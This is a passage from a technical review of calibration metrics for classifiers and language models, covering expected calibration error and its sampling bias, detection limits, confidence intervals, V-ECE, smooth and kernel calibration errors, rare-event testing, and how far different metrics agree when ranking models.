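Since ECE is positive even under perfect calibration, an evaluator needs a threshold for calling a system miscalibrated. The usual approach is a hypothesis test, in which the evaluator works out how ECE would vary if the system were perfectly calibrated. The evaluator then sets the threshold so that such a system would exceed it only 5% of the time, which is the false-alarm rate. The miss rate is the share of test sets on which a miscalibrated system stays below the threshold. A higher threshold lowers the false-alarm rate but raises the miss rate, and only more data or a better test can lower both.

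With 15 equal-count bins and confidences near 0.9, the normal approximation gives a perfectly calibrated model a 5% chance of an ECE above about 0.09 on 200 cases, or above about 0.03 on 2,000. An ECE of 0.08 on 200 cases is therefore not significant evidence of miscalibration at the 5% level.

Roelofs and colleagues measured miss rates in a simulation where confidences were spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the true frequency was the confidence raised to a power d. With d = 1 the system is perfectly calibrated. With d = 1.5, it is right 35% of the time when it states 0.5, and its L2 error is about 11%. At a 5% false-alarm rate, they found these limits:

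- Detecting an error of 2% takes more than 10,000 cases.
- With fewer than 500 cases, the error has to exceed 10% for reliable detection.

The sweep missed fewer miscalibrated systems than standard ECE did, particularly below 10,000 cases, but these limits apply to both.

These figures depend on the system being tested. A system whose confidences are close to 1 produces less sampling noise than one whose confidences are spread out, and a different calibration curve may be easier or harder to detect. The figures also concern the average error over all predictions. If a decision depends on one range of probabilities, the number of cases in that range matters more. For example, the classifier in the first section gave 1,000 requests a day a 0.05 probability of harm. At a 5% false-alarm rate and a 20% miss rate, about 50 labelled requests from that group are enough to reveal a true frequency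 of 0.15, but revealing a frequency of 0.07 takes about 1,000. If only one test request in 50 scores near 0.05, getting those 1,000 would take a test set of about 50,000.

### Tests of perfect calibration

Statisticians tested calibration long before machine-learning researchers adopted ECE. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test, designed for logistic regression, sorts predictions into bins and compares the observed number of events in each bin with the number the stated probabilities imply. It squares each difference, divides it by the expected count, and adds up the results. The evaluator rejects calibration if the total is too large to attribute to chance.

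*T-Cal* (2022) examines how small a calibration error such a test can detect. It fixes the false-alarm rate, assumes the calibration curve has a certain smoothness, and looks for the test with the lowest worst-case miss rate over all such curves with at least a given error. The detection limit is the smallest error that keeps this miss rate acceptable. Without a smoothness assumption, the curve could swing above and below the diagonal so quickly that no finite test set would reveal the error.

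Matsubara, Tax and colleagues (2023), in *TCE*, turn the test into a metric. For every prediction in a bin, they test whether the outcomes in the bin are compatible with that prediction's stated probability, and they report the percentage of predictions that fail. They do this because, as the previous section noted, a tiny absolute gap can be a serious error when the event is rare.

Matsubara and colleagues point out that a perfectly calibrated classifier should fail about 5% of these tests at the 5% level. This holds only if the predictions in a bin are nearly equal. Suppose 10,000 predictions from a perfectly calibrated classifier are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.5. The observed frequency will be close to 0.45, with a standard error of 0.005, so the test rejects every prediction outside roughly 0.44 to 0.46, which is about 80% of the predictions. Matsubara and colleagues' binning algorithm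 reduces this problem by limiting the number of cases in each bin. Even so, the percentage of rejected predictions depends on the size of the test set as well as the size of the error, so percentages from test sets of different sizes aren't comparable.

### Confidence intervals

A confidence interval shows how large the calibration error could be, whereas a significance test shows only whether the data rule out perfect calibration. Evaluators often calculate the interval by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new test sets from the original one, with replacement, and measuring how much the estimate varies. Roelofs and colleagues focused on bias partly because they thought resampling could account for the variance.

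Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024) showed in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* that the bootstrap is unreliable when the calibration error is small. In simulations with 100 cases, 90% bootstrap intervals contained the true error much less than 90% of the time for nearly calibrated models. One likely reason is that resampling duplicates some predictions. Copies of the same prediction always err in the same direction, which looks like systematic miscalibration and raises the estimate.

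Their own method starts from a debiased estimate of the squared L2 error. The random variation of this estimate follows a different formula when the model is perfectly calibrated than when it isn't, so a single standard formula would fail in one of the two cases. Their interval cannot extend below zero, and it includes zero if the estimate is no larger than a calibrated model could plausibly produce. Taking square roots gives an interval for the L2 error itself. In the same simulations, these intervals reached their target and were shorter than those from two other valid methods.

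The choice of interval method changed the conclusion for a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease. The model's estimated calibration error was 4.5%. The bootstrap interval ran from 3.0% to 11.3%, which suggests miscalibration, but the new interval ran from 0 to 8.3%, so it is consistent with perfect calibration.

The July 2026 version of the paper applies the method to four small open language models that stated their confidence on 100 business-ethics questions from MMLU. Standard ECE with 20 bins was 37%, 14%, 9% and 7%, but only the first model was significantly miscalibrated. An ECE of 7% is weak evidence of miscalibration here. By the formula for the expected gap, a perfectly calibrated model would average 7% if its stated confidences were all near 0.8 and fell into five bins of 20 questions.

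Sun and colleagues suggest that a provider whose interval reaches zero can argue that its model is indistinguishable from a calibrated one. In a safety evaluation, accepting that argument would favor providers with small test sets, because less data makes the interval wider and more likely to reach zero. With 100 questions, an error of 10% could easily go unnoticed. The upper end of the interval is more useful. On CIFAR-10, one network had an estimated error of 1.05% after temperature scaling, with an interval from 0 to 2.3%, so even 10,000 test images could not rule out an error of 2%. This is consistent with the detection limit from 2022.

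Intervals also help compare systems. On CIFAR-100, the same network design had a calibration error of 5.2% (4.3% to 6.0%) with temperature scaling and 7.7% (6.8% to 8.4%) with focal loss, a training method meant to reduce overconfidence. The intervals don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

A larger test set doesn't help if the system saw the cases in training. Sun and colleagues evaluated a network that had overfitted its training images. Mixing those images into the test set lowered the estimated error, and testing on them alone brought it close to zero. The same could happen with a language model whose training data included the benchmark questions.

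### Guaranteed upper bounds

Sun and colleagues' intervals are exact only in the limit of large test sets, and they assume a smooth calibration curve. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2025) instead derives upper bounds on the L1 calibration error of a two-class system. These bounds hold for any test-set size, with a probability that the evaluator chooses.

They offer two ways to get such a bound. The first assumes that the calibration curve doesn't go up and down too much in total, which is true of any curve that only rises. The second adds a small random amount to every probability the classifier states. This mixes predictions with nearby original scores, so the new calibration curve is guaranteed to be smooth whatever the old one looked like. Noise with a scale of about 0.016 hardly affected how well three classifiers separated the classes. However,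 the bound applies to the classifier with the noise added, so the operator has to deploy that version.

Even the better method, with added noise, needs about 10 million cases to guarantee that the error is bounded to within 0.01 to 0.02. In theory, halving that margin takes eight times as much data. This is compatible with the 2022 figure of 10,000 cases, which can reveal a 2% error that follows a simple curve but can't certify that no larger error exists, whatever shape the curve has. Ciosek and colleagues also tried ordinary ECE on four artificial calibration curves. It was very competitive on three, but on the fourth its error stayed large however much data they added.

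Berta and colleagues use an estimate that, on average, does not exceed the true calibration error. They also prove that every estimator of the L1 error is biased, even in the simplest setting.

The 2022 advice on bins and bias correction still holds after this later work, but the evaluator should also report an interval with the corrected estimate, and should not use the ordinary bootstrap when the error may be small. The interval from Sun and colleagues can't simply accompany a standard ECE or a sweep estimate, because their theory covers the L2 error and equal-width bins. They leave the L1 form and unequal bins to future work.

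The test set must be larger still when there are more classes. *Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under ℓp Error* (2025) notes that, under one natural definition of distance from calibration, the number of cases needed to test for perfect calibration is exponential in the number of classes. An evaluator can reduce the number of cases needed by testing for only some kinds of miscalibration. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) considers only the miscalibration that a chosen set of adjustments to the stated probabilities could exploit, so the number of cases needed depends on how flexible that set is. An operator who acts on two fixed thresholds may therefore need far fewer cases than one who wants every stated probability to be right.

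## What can be measured without bins?

Binning lets errors cancel within a bin and can make the result jump when predictions cross a bin edge. V-ECE avoids bins but still estimates the true calibration error. Smooth ECE and the kernel calibration errors define new quantities, so an evaluator can't compare their values with an ECE or with each other.

### V-ECE: measuring how much recalibration helps

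Perfect recalibration removes the calibration term from the Brier score and leaves the other terms alone. The resulting drop in the score is therefore the squared L2 calibration error. Nobody has the perfect recalibration function, but Berta and colleagues approximate it with cross-validation:

1. Split the test set at random into five parts.
2. On four parts, train a model to predict the outcome from the stated probabilities alone. This model is the recalibration function.
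3. On the fifth part, subtract the Brier score of the recalibrated probabilities from that of the original ones.
4. Repeat until each part has been held out once, and average the differences.

The first section's classifier gives each of 1,000 requests a 0.05 probability of harm when 150 are harmful, so its squared calibration error is (0.15 − 0.05)² = 0.01. If the recalibration function returns 0.15, the Brier score falls from 0.1375 to 0.1275, a drop of exactly 0.01. If it returns 0.08, the drop is only 0.0051. If it returns 0.30, the score gets worse and the estimate is −0.0125.

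No fixed proper score produces the L1 error, so Berta and colleagues use a loss that changes with the original prediction. With two classes, the evaluator takes the outcome minus the stated probability for each held-out request, reverses the sign if the recalibrated probability is lower than the stated one, and averages the results. In the example, each of the 150 harmful requests contributes 0.95 and each of the 850 harmless ones contributes −0.05, which averages to 0.10, the true gap. Recalibrated values of 0.08 or 0.30 would give the same result as 0.15, because only the direction of the correction matters.

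This makes the L1 error much easier to recover. In simulations with a known true error, the median V-ECE estimate was 84% of the true L1 error with two classes and about 70% with more than two. The median estimate of the squared error was less than half the true value.

### A guarantee in one direction

A poor recalibration function can only lower the expected estimate, because the evaluator scores the function on held-out data. Averaged over many test sets, V-ECE therefore never exceeds the true error, whereas sampling noise inflates ECE. Individual estimates can still be too high, as about a quarter were in the two-class simulations. Berta and colleagues also replace negative estimates with zero. This can push the average above the true error, but by no more than the standard deviation of the original estimate.

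A lower bound on calibration error, such as V-ECE, is less useful for safety than an upper bound. A high V-ECE is good evidence of miscalibration, but a low one may only mean that the recalibration function did not detect it. An evaluator who has to show that the error is small needs an upper bound, such as those in the previous section.

V-ECE can also split the L1 error into overconfidence and underconfidence, which add up to the total. Other versions of the loss give some classes more weight or ignore gaps below a chosen tolerance. An evaluator could use class weights to make errors on a dangerous class count more.

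### Does V-ECE put models in the right order?

Berta and colleagues tested this on 22 two-class and 21 multiclass datasets of tabular data, with eight models for each. They fitted a calibration curve to each model's real predictions and outcomes, then drew new outcomes from that curve, so they knew the true error exactly. For each dataset, they ranked the eight models by true error and by each estimator. They measured the agreement between the two rankings with the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

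The paper's text and its tables give different correlations, although the pattern is the same in both:

| Error measured | V-ECE (text) | Best other (text) | V-ECE (table) | Best other (table) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiclass, L1 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Multiclass, Euclidean distance | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Multiclass, squared distance | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Two classes, L1 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
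| Two classes, squared | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

The multiclass result is weaker than it looks. Three of the four competitors were versions of V-ECE with different recalibration functions, and the fourth was a kernel density estimator that overestimated the error in nearly every simulation. So the comparison mostly shows that V-ECE's default recalibration function, a set of decision trees that corrects a temperature-scaled starting point, beats simpler ones. According to the text, its lead over the runner-up was statistically significant for only one of the three errors.

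With two classes, V-ECE ranked models by L1 error less well than several older methods. In the table, ordinary ECE with 15 equal-width bins had a correlation of 0.79 and identified the best-calibrated of the eight models in 59% of simulations, compared with 32% for V-ECE. Berta and colleagues explain that an overestimate shared by all the models doesn't change their order. ECE can therefore be a poor estimate of the error and still a good way to compare two-class models on the same test set.

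The case for replacing the debiased estimator is also unsettled. According to the text, V-ECE estimates the two-class squared error significantly more accurately, but the table shows no significant difference. All of these results come from tabular data. Many of the two-class models were already well calibrated, with a median true L1 error of 0.012, and every estimator is least accurate in that range.

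### Smooth ECE and the distance from calibration

Smooth ECE, which Błasiok and Nakkiran published in 2024, has no bin edges. It takes each prediction's error, y_i − p_i, and spreads it over the neighbouring probabilities as a bell curve of width σ. Nearby errors of opposite sign then cancel gradually, depending on how far apart they are. Berta and colleagues give the formula as

smECE(σ) = (1/n) ∫₀¹ | Σ_i K_σ(t − p_i)(y_i − p_i) | dt

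where K_σ is the bell curve, reflected at 0 and 1 so that none of it falls outside the range. The evaluator doesn't choose σ. A wider curve allows more cancellation, so smECE(σ) falls as σ rises, and the reported value is the point at which the two are equal.

The distance from calibration is the average absolute difference between a system's stated probabilities and those of the nearest perfectly calibrated system. Three examples show how it differs from the true calibration error. The first two are the earlier example with two equally common kinds of case, before and after the small change in one probability that made ECE fall sharply. The third is Nixon and colleagues' set of 450 wrong and 550 right predictions. The values are calculated as if each example were the whole population.

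| Stated probabilities | True L1 error | ECE, ten bins | Smooth ECE | Distance from calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.499 (never), 0.501 (always) | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.020 | at most 0.001 |
| 0.499 (never), 0.4999 (always) | 0.500 | below 0.001 | 0.013 | at most 0.0006 |
| 0.52 (all wrong), 0.58 (all right) | 0.465 | 0.003 | 0.105 | at most 0.03 |

Smooth ECE is nearly the same in the first two rows. In the third row, it reveals a problem that ECE with ten bins misses. Its value doesn't depend on the placement of bin edges.

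Smooth ECE is still far below the true L1 error in all three rows, by design. The third system is close to one that always states 0.55, which would be perfectly calibrated. If an operator treats 0.52 and 0.58 as practically the same, smooth ECE is a good measure. If the operator has a threshold between them, the L1 error is more relevant, because the predictions on each side are wrong by 0.42 or more.

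Smoothing doesn't remove sampling bias either. In Berta and colleagues' two-class simulations, smooth ECE exceeded the true L1 error 87% of the time, with a median ratio of 1.43. It still ranked the models nearly as well as any other method.

### Kernel calibration errors

A kernel is a function that measures how similar two predictions are. Kernel calibration errors use it to combine evidence from similar predictions without sorting them into bins. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (Moskvichev and Sejdinovic, 2025) calls the version developed by Widmann and colleagues the joint kernel calibration error (JKCE) and proposes a conditional version, CKCE.

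The difference is easiest to see in a small example adapted from their paper. A classifier gives one kind of request a 0.3 probability of harm and another kind 0.6. In both kinds, half the requests are harmful, so the gaps are 0.2 and 0.1. Let s be the share of requests of the first kind, and let the kernel treat predictions as similar only if they are identical. Then

JKCE = 2(0.2s)² + 2(0.1(1 − s))²

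CKCE = 2(0.2)² + 2(0.1)² = 0.10

The factor of 2 appears because the probabilities of "harmful" and "harmless" are wrong by the same amount. Unlike CKCE, JKCE weights each gap by how often the classifier outputs that probability.

| Share of requests given 0.3 | True L1 error | JKCE | CKCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.065 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.017 | 0.10 |

Real predictions rarely repeat exactly, so Moskvichev and Sejdinovic use a kernel that gives partial credit for similarity:

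k(p, q) = p·q + exp( −‖p − q‖² / 2γ² )

Here p and q are two vectors of stated probabilities. The bandwidth γ determines how close two vectors must be to count as similar, so it works much like bin width. Moskvichev and Sejdinovic set γ with the median heuristic, a standard rule based on the median distance between data points.

With n test cases, let K be the table of similarities between all pairs of predictions. Let R be the table of products (y_i − q_i)·(y_j − q_j), where y_i is a vector with a 1 for the class that occurred and 0 elsewhere. For classification, their estimate is

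CKCE = Tr[ (K + λnI)⁻¹ R (K + λnI)⁻¹ K ]

where I is the identity matrix and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. This is equivalent to fitting a smooth function that predicts the system's error from its stated probabilities, and then measuring how large that function is. The second tuning parameter, λ, keeps the function from following noise, and they set it to n^(−1/4).

In theory, CKCE is zero only when the system has full-vector calibration, the strictest of the three properties in the first section. Other values have no direct interpretation, so a CKCE of 0.03 does not mean that probabilities are off by 3 percentage points. The estimate also changes with γ, λ and the size of the test set, so it is only useful for comparing systems on the same data with the same settings, which is what Moskvichev and Sejdinovic designed it for.

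### How well CKCE ranks models

Moskvichev and Sejdinovic compared four models on CIFAR-10. Three were neural networks: LeNet (73% accuracy), DenseNet (92%) and ResNet (94%). The fourth gave each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1 for every image. Computed on all 10,000 test images, CKCE, JKCE and ECE gave the same ranking. The constant model was the best calibrated, followed by ResNet, DenseNet and LeNet.

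They then drew 1,000 random samples of 500 images and checked how often each metric reproduced this exact order. CKCE did so in 700 samples, and JKCE in just over half. JKCE's estimator is unbiased, but its estimates varied too much between samples to rank the models reliably.

This is modest evidence for CKCE. It comes from a single set of four models, and "correct" means the order on the full test set, because the true order is unknown. The experiment also used an unusual form of ECE, which measured full-vector calibration by dividing each class's probability into three equal intervals. This is much coarser than the usual 10 to 20 bins for confidence. In a separate test on simulated data, where the right answer was known, CKCE was generally the most reliable metric for telling calibrated models from miscalibrated ones when the sample was small. All three metrics succeeded with enough data.

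Moskvichev and Sejdinovic also changed the mix of inputs without changing the calibration curve. CKCE stayed constant while JKCE and ECE changed, which they consider an advantage of CKCE. On ImageNet photographs made up to 50% darker or brighter, a vision transformer was always better calibrated than a ResNet according to CKCE, whereas according to JKCE, which model was better calibrated depended on the brightness.

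That stability helps in choosing a model, but it could mislead an operator monitoring a deployed system. In the table above, CKCE is the same in both rows, although the average error is 0.19 in one and 0.11 in the other. If users start sending more of the requests that a classifier misjudges, the operator's losses rise, but CKCE is designed not to reflect this.

### When the event is rare

When an event is rare, even a serious understatement of its risk produces only a small absolute gap between the predicted and observed rates. A low ECE may therefore be weak evidence that a detector of rare attacks is well calibrated. Matsubara and colleagues designed their test-based calibration error (TCE) to address this problem.

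TCE still uses bins. It is the percentage of predictions that fail the test described in the previous section. By default, it forms the bins by merging neighbouring predictions until the observed frequency rises from bin to bin, while keeping between 5% and 20% of the test set in each bin.

Matsubara and colleagues trained one simulated classifier on data where the event occurred half the time and another where it occurred 1% of the time. They then tested each on data with the same frequency and on data where the frequency had changed:

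| Frequency in training | Frequency in test | ECE | TCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.0138 | 7% |
| 50% | 40% | 0.0963 | 96% |
| 50% | 60% | 0.1097 | 99% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.0017 | 3% |
| 1% | 0% | 0.0094 | 96% |
| 1% | 2% | 0.0139 | 92% |

In the last row, the event is twice as common as in the classifier's training data, yet ECE is about the same as in the first row, where the classifier is well calibrated. TCE differs clearly between the two rows.

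TCE measures how detectable an error is rather than its size. It is 96% both when the frequency falls from 50% to 40% and when it falls from 1% to 0%. It also depends on the bins. In the fifth row, using ten equal-count bins reduces it from 96% to 69%. For a rare harm, an evaluator could also report the ratio of observed to predicted events to show how far the risk is understated.

### Low calibration error without useful predictions

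The constant model in the CIFAR-10 experiment has the best calibration but an accuracy of only 10%. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the corresponding model has an accuracy of 0.1% and an ECE of 0.003, while a ResNet with 80% accuracy has an ECE of 0.316. Any system that always states the base rate, like the first section's classifier that always states 0.5, will score zero on every metric in this section, apart from sampling error.

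One less obvious way to get a low score is to add easy cases to the test set. Suppose a classifier's probabilities are wrong by 0.10 on average over 1,000 difficult requests. If the evaluator adds 9,000 harmless greetings that the classifier handles almost perfectly, the average error falls to about 0.01, although the classifier hasn't changed.

Opposite errors can also cancel out. In *JUCAL*, Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) describe networks that are overconfident on inputs unlike their training data and underconfident on familiar ones, yet calibrated on average over a validation set. If a classifier states 0.9 for two equally common groups of requests and is right 97% of the time on the familiar group and 83% on the unfamiliar one, it is right 90% of the time overall, so its calibration error is zero. The metrics in this section would not detect the problem, because they use only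 the stated probabilities and the outcomes. Moskvichev and Sejdinovic note that the kernel in CKCE can also include group membership, but someone must then choose which groups to examine.

Temperature scaling can't fix this kind of error because it shifts confidence in the same direction on every input. Heiss and colleagues work with ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks. They fit two numbers, a temperature applied to each network's predictions and a factor that scales the disagreement between networks. The networks usually disagree more on unfamiliar inputs, so the factor can lower confidence there without lowering it much elsewhere. In text classification, this improved the logarithmic score by up to 15% over existing methods. The score measures the quality of predictions overall, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from unfamiliar inputs.

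### The limit of proper scores

A proper score does penalise the constant model, whose logarithmic score on CIFAR-10 was 2.303, far worse than LeNet's 0.823 or ResNet's 0.355. But, as with the Brier score in the first section, a system whose probabilities are wrong can still score well through discrimination, which means separating cases where the event occurs from cases where it doesn't.

Proper scores can also rank the same forecasts differently, as Merkle and Steyvers showed in 2013. Suppose 1% of a group of requests are harmful. System A gives every request in the group a 0.0001 probability of being harmful, and system B gives every request 0.05.

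| System | Stated probability | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0001 | 0.0100 | 0.092 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.0115 | 0.081 |

Lower is better for both scores. A has the better Brier score, although it understates the risk a hundredfold, because its squared gap is smaller. B has the better logarithmic score, although it overstates the risk fivefold, because the logarithmic score heavily penalises giving a near-zero probability to something that then happens. Where a missed attack is much worse than a false alarm, the logarithmic score better reflects the operator's priorities.

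The V-ECE procedure gives two numbers, the drop in the score after recalibration and the score that remains. An evaluator can report both instead of choosing between calibration error and a proper score. Perfect recalibration would remove half of the Brier score for the first section's classifier that states 0.6 and 0.4, and none of it for the one that always states 0.5. A fitted recalibration function will usually make the drop somewhat too small and the remainder too large, so part of what looks like poor discrimination may still be miscalibration.

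## Do calibration metrics rank classifiers the same way?

When an evaluator uses a calibration metric to choose between classifiers, only how the metric ranks them matters. Values from different metrics aren't comparable. ECE, for example, runs from 0 to 1, while the logarithmic score has no upper limit. Researchers therefore rank the same classifiers with each metric and check how similar the rankings are.

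Calibration metrics can agree and still be wrong, because they can share a flaw. In Nixon and colleagues' cancellation example, ECE and the static calibration error agreed but missed nearly all of the true error. To show that a ranking is correct, researchers need simulations with a known true error, like those Berta and colleagues used to test V-ECE. Two metrics can also disagree without either being wrong, since they may measure different things.

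Two statistics are common. Spearman's ρ uses the difference d between a system's two ranks, with n systems in total:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

Kendall's τ is the share of classifier pairs that both metrics rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Both statistics run from −1 (reversed rankings) to 1 (identical rankings), but τ is usually closer to zero on the same data.

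### Eight recalibration methods on CIFAR-10

In an early test, Nixon and colleagues recalibrated one network's CIFAR-10 probabilities in eight ways and ranked the results with all 32 of their metric variants. Six of the eight methods ranked first under at least one variant. A form of histogram binning ranked first most often, under 10 variants, while temperature scaling ranked first under four, including standard ECE.

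Only 24 of the 32 variants are distinct metrics. Half of the variants use only the top class, whose probability can't be below 0.1 when there are ten classes, so a cut-off of 0.01 removes nothing.

The table shows each method's rank under four of them:

| Recalibration method | ECE | ECE with equal-count bins | Static calibration error | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
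| Bootstrap histogram binning | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Temperature scaling fitted to ECE | 3 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Matrix scaling | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Isotonic regression | 5 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Class-conditional histogram binning | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Neural-network scaling | 7 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Vector scaling | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7 |

The last two metrics cover every class and differ only in their bins, and their rankings of the eight methods are nearly identical (ρ = 0.98). The first two also differ only in their bins but use just the top class, and their rankings agree weakly (ρ = 0.31). For two random rankings of eight methods, ρ has a standard deviation of 0.38, so agreement this weak could easily arise by chance.

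Changing the norm can affect the ranking even more. One variant bins the top-class confidences separately for each predicted class. Its L1 form ranks class-conditional histogram binning first and bootstrap histogram binning second, while its L2 form ranks them last and second to last. The rank correlation (ρ) between the two forms is −0.40.

### Changing the bins and changing the metric

Nixon and colleagues also ranked the eight methods by each metric with 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins. They recommended equal-count bins because the rankings were more consistent across bin counts, with an average correlation of 0.593 against 0.368 for equal-width bins. Rankings were also more stable for metrics that cover all classes than for top-class metrics (0.604 against 0.357).

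A separate experiment used different metrics to rank ten networks of the same design and measured how well the rankings agreed. It did this on each of three datasets, including Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing).

| Variants compared with each other | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-width bins | 0.578 | 0.294 | 0.157 |
| Equal-count bins | 0.508 | 0.206 | 0.116 |
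| L1 norm | 0.431 | 0.203 | 0.348 |
| L2 norm | 0.605 | 0.272 | 0.194 |

Here the equal-count variants agree slightly less on all three datasets. This is compatible with the result of the first experiment, which compares a metric with itself at another number of bins. Equal-count variants do well there because their bins already divide the crowded range near 1, so adding more bins has less effect. The second experiment compares metrics that may differ in the classes they cover, the norm or the cut-off, and stable bins don't remove those differences.

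Equal-count bins may increase the differences between top-class and all-class metrics. When a metric covers all classes, most of the stated probabilities are close to zero, so most equal-count bins are too. In a top-class metric, equal-count bins are concentrated at high confidences instead. In the table of eight methods, the ρ between the top-class and all-class metrics is 0.38 with equal-width bins and exactly 0 with equal-count bins.

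The evidence for the L2 norm is mixed. Nixon and colleagues recommend it, and it improved agreement on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. But it reduced agreement on MNIST, and L2 rankings were less stable than L1 rankings when the number of bins changed (0.425 for L2, 0.535 for L1).

The formula printed in the paper for these correlations uses the absolute difference in ranks instead of its square. With eight methods, that formula can't give a value below 0.62, so the published 0.368 must come from a different calculation, presumably the standard one.

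### A benchmark of 117,702 networks

Eight versions of one network are a narrow basis for conclusions about metrics. In *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, Tao and colleagues used a public collection of image classifiers with 39,234 different designs. Each design had been trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120 (120 ImageNet classes at 16 by 16 pixels), which gives 117,702 networks. They computed 102 measurements for each network, 90 of them from five binned metrics with nine different bin counts, before and after temperature scaling.

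Most metrics ranked the networks much as ECE did, despite ECE's known faults. These included ECE with equal-count bins, the Brier and logarithmic scores, and two metrics without bins, one that uses a kernel and one that compares running totals of stated probabilities and outcomes. The pattern was similar for eleven vision transformers.

The class-wise metrics agreed less. On ImageNet16-120, the class-wise metric with equal-count bins correlated negatively with the others, and Tao and colleagues concluded that it may not be reliable. They suggest that its bins give too much weight to unlikely classes and group the higher probabilities together. That would explain the disagreement, but it doesn't show which metric is wrong. If an unlikely class is the dangerous one, the evaluator needs to check its small probabilities. A better reason for caution is that the test set has only about 25 images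 per class, so many of the bins for a class contain hardly any examples of it.

The benchmark and the earlier test compared very different systems, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Tao and colleagues' networks ranged from poor to good, so the differences between them were often large enough for any reasonable metric to detect. The eight recalibration methods all started from the same network and were designed to improve its calibration. Tao and colleagues also found lower agreement among seven large pretrained models after temperature scaling. High agreement across a wide range of systems is therefore weak evidence that metrics will agree on a shortlist of good ones.

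ECE rankings also depended on the dataset. A design's rank on CIFAR-10 barely predicted its rank on CIFAR-100 and did not predict its rank on ImageNet16-120 at all. Choosing a better metric can't make up for testing a classifier on the wrong kind of data.

### Does ECE agree with proper scores?

In *Clustered Calibration*, Lavi, Shapira and Rappoport (2025) compared 21 sets of probabilities, one uncalibrated and 20 recalibrated, on six tabular datasets. They used tree-based classifiers of six sizes and averaged the Spearman correlations over the sizes. Their table includes the local calibration error, a 2022 metric that compares confidence with accuracy among similar cases, and AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one.

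| Metric | With Brier score | With accuracy | With AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.939 | −0.832 | −0.224 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.877 | −0.695 | −0.502 |
| Local calibration error | 0.211 | −0.324 | 0.525 |

The correlation of 0.94 follows mostly from the Brier decomposition, so it is weaker support for ECE than it looks. The "ECE" here is an L2 version with equal-count bins, so its square estimates the calibration term of the Brier score. Recalibration mainly changes that term. Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to the scores, lowered the average ECE from 0.130 to 0.026 and the Brier score from 0.110 to 0.090. The squared ECE fell by 0.016, about four-fifths of the drop in the Brier score. ECE and the Brier score could agree much less across classifiers that differ in discrimination.

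The local calibration error ranks classifiers differently from most of the other metrics, and it was higher for methods with better AUC. It clearly responds to something the other metrics don't, but we can't tell from the correlations whether that is useful information about local errors.

Results for language models are less uniform. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) pooled several models and methods of obtaining confidence, and found an average τ of 0.64 between ECE and the Brier score on four datasets. If there are no ties, the two metrics put 82% of pairs in the same order. If the values were normally distributed, this τ would correspond to a Spearman correlation of about 0.83. Unlike in Lavi and colleagues' results, no metric correlated meaningfully with accuracy.

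### When metrics have different targets

Some metrics disagree because they measure different things, so more data won't make them agree. Lavi and colleagues give an example with two equally common groups, in which the event occurs 70% and 30% of the time. Predicting 0.5 for everyone gives an ECE of 0 and a logarithmic score of 0.693. Predicting 0.6 for the first group and 0.4 for the second improves the logarithmic score to 0.632 but raises ECE to 0.1.

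ECE is correct to rank the second forecast lower, because the true calibration error also rises from 0 to 0.1. They blame ECE's fixed bins for this ranking, but no other binning would help. The second forecast is less well calibrated but more informative, and the two metrics measure different parts of this change.

*Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports a more extreme case. Of the languages tested, LLaMA-3 had its worst ECE in Chinese (0.419), but its Brier score there (0.196) was its second best for any non-English language. Since ECE can't exceed the square root of the Brier score, calibration error accounts for at least about 90% of this score (0.419² = 0.176). The rest is small because nearly all the answers were wrong, which left little uncertainty about the outcome. If every answer had the same confidence, these figures would imply a confidence of about 44% and an accuracy of 2%.

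The paper advises against interpreting calibration metrics when accuracy is at or below chance. In a safety evaluation, following this advice would discard an important warning. An operator who relies on those confidences needs to know that they are about 40 points too high, and the Brier ranking does not show this.

Accuracy also complicates other comparisons. If two models always state the same confidence q, and each model's accuracy a is below q, then each model's ECE is q − a, so the more accurate model gets the lower ECE. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, found a correlation of −0.67 between accuracy gaps and ECE gaps across 40 comparisons of language models. They propose comparing models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong, or reweighting one model's answers until its accuracy matches the other's. Rankings often reversed after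 these adjustments.

But an operator can't use the adjusted ranking to decide which model's probabilities to trust. Suppose model A always gives a confidence of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time, while model B always gives 0.7 and is right 60% of the time. A is perfectly calibrated, and B has an ECE of 0.1. Reweighting A's answers to an accuracy of 60% raises its ECE to 0.3, so B now appears better calibrated. The adjustment may help a researcher study how models assign confidence to right and wrong answers, but it doesn't measure whether answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time in use.

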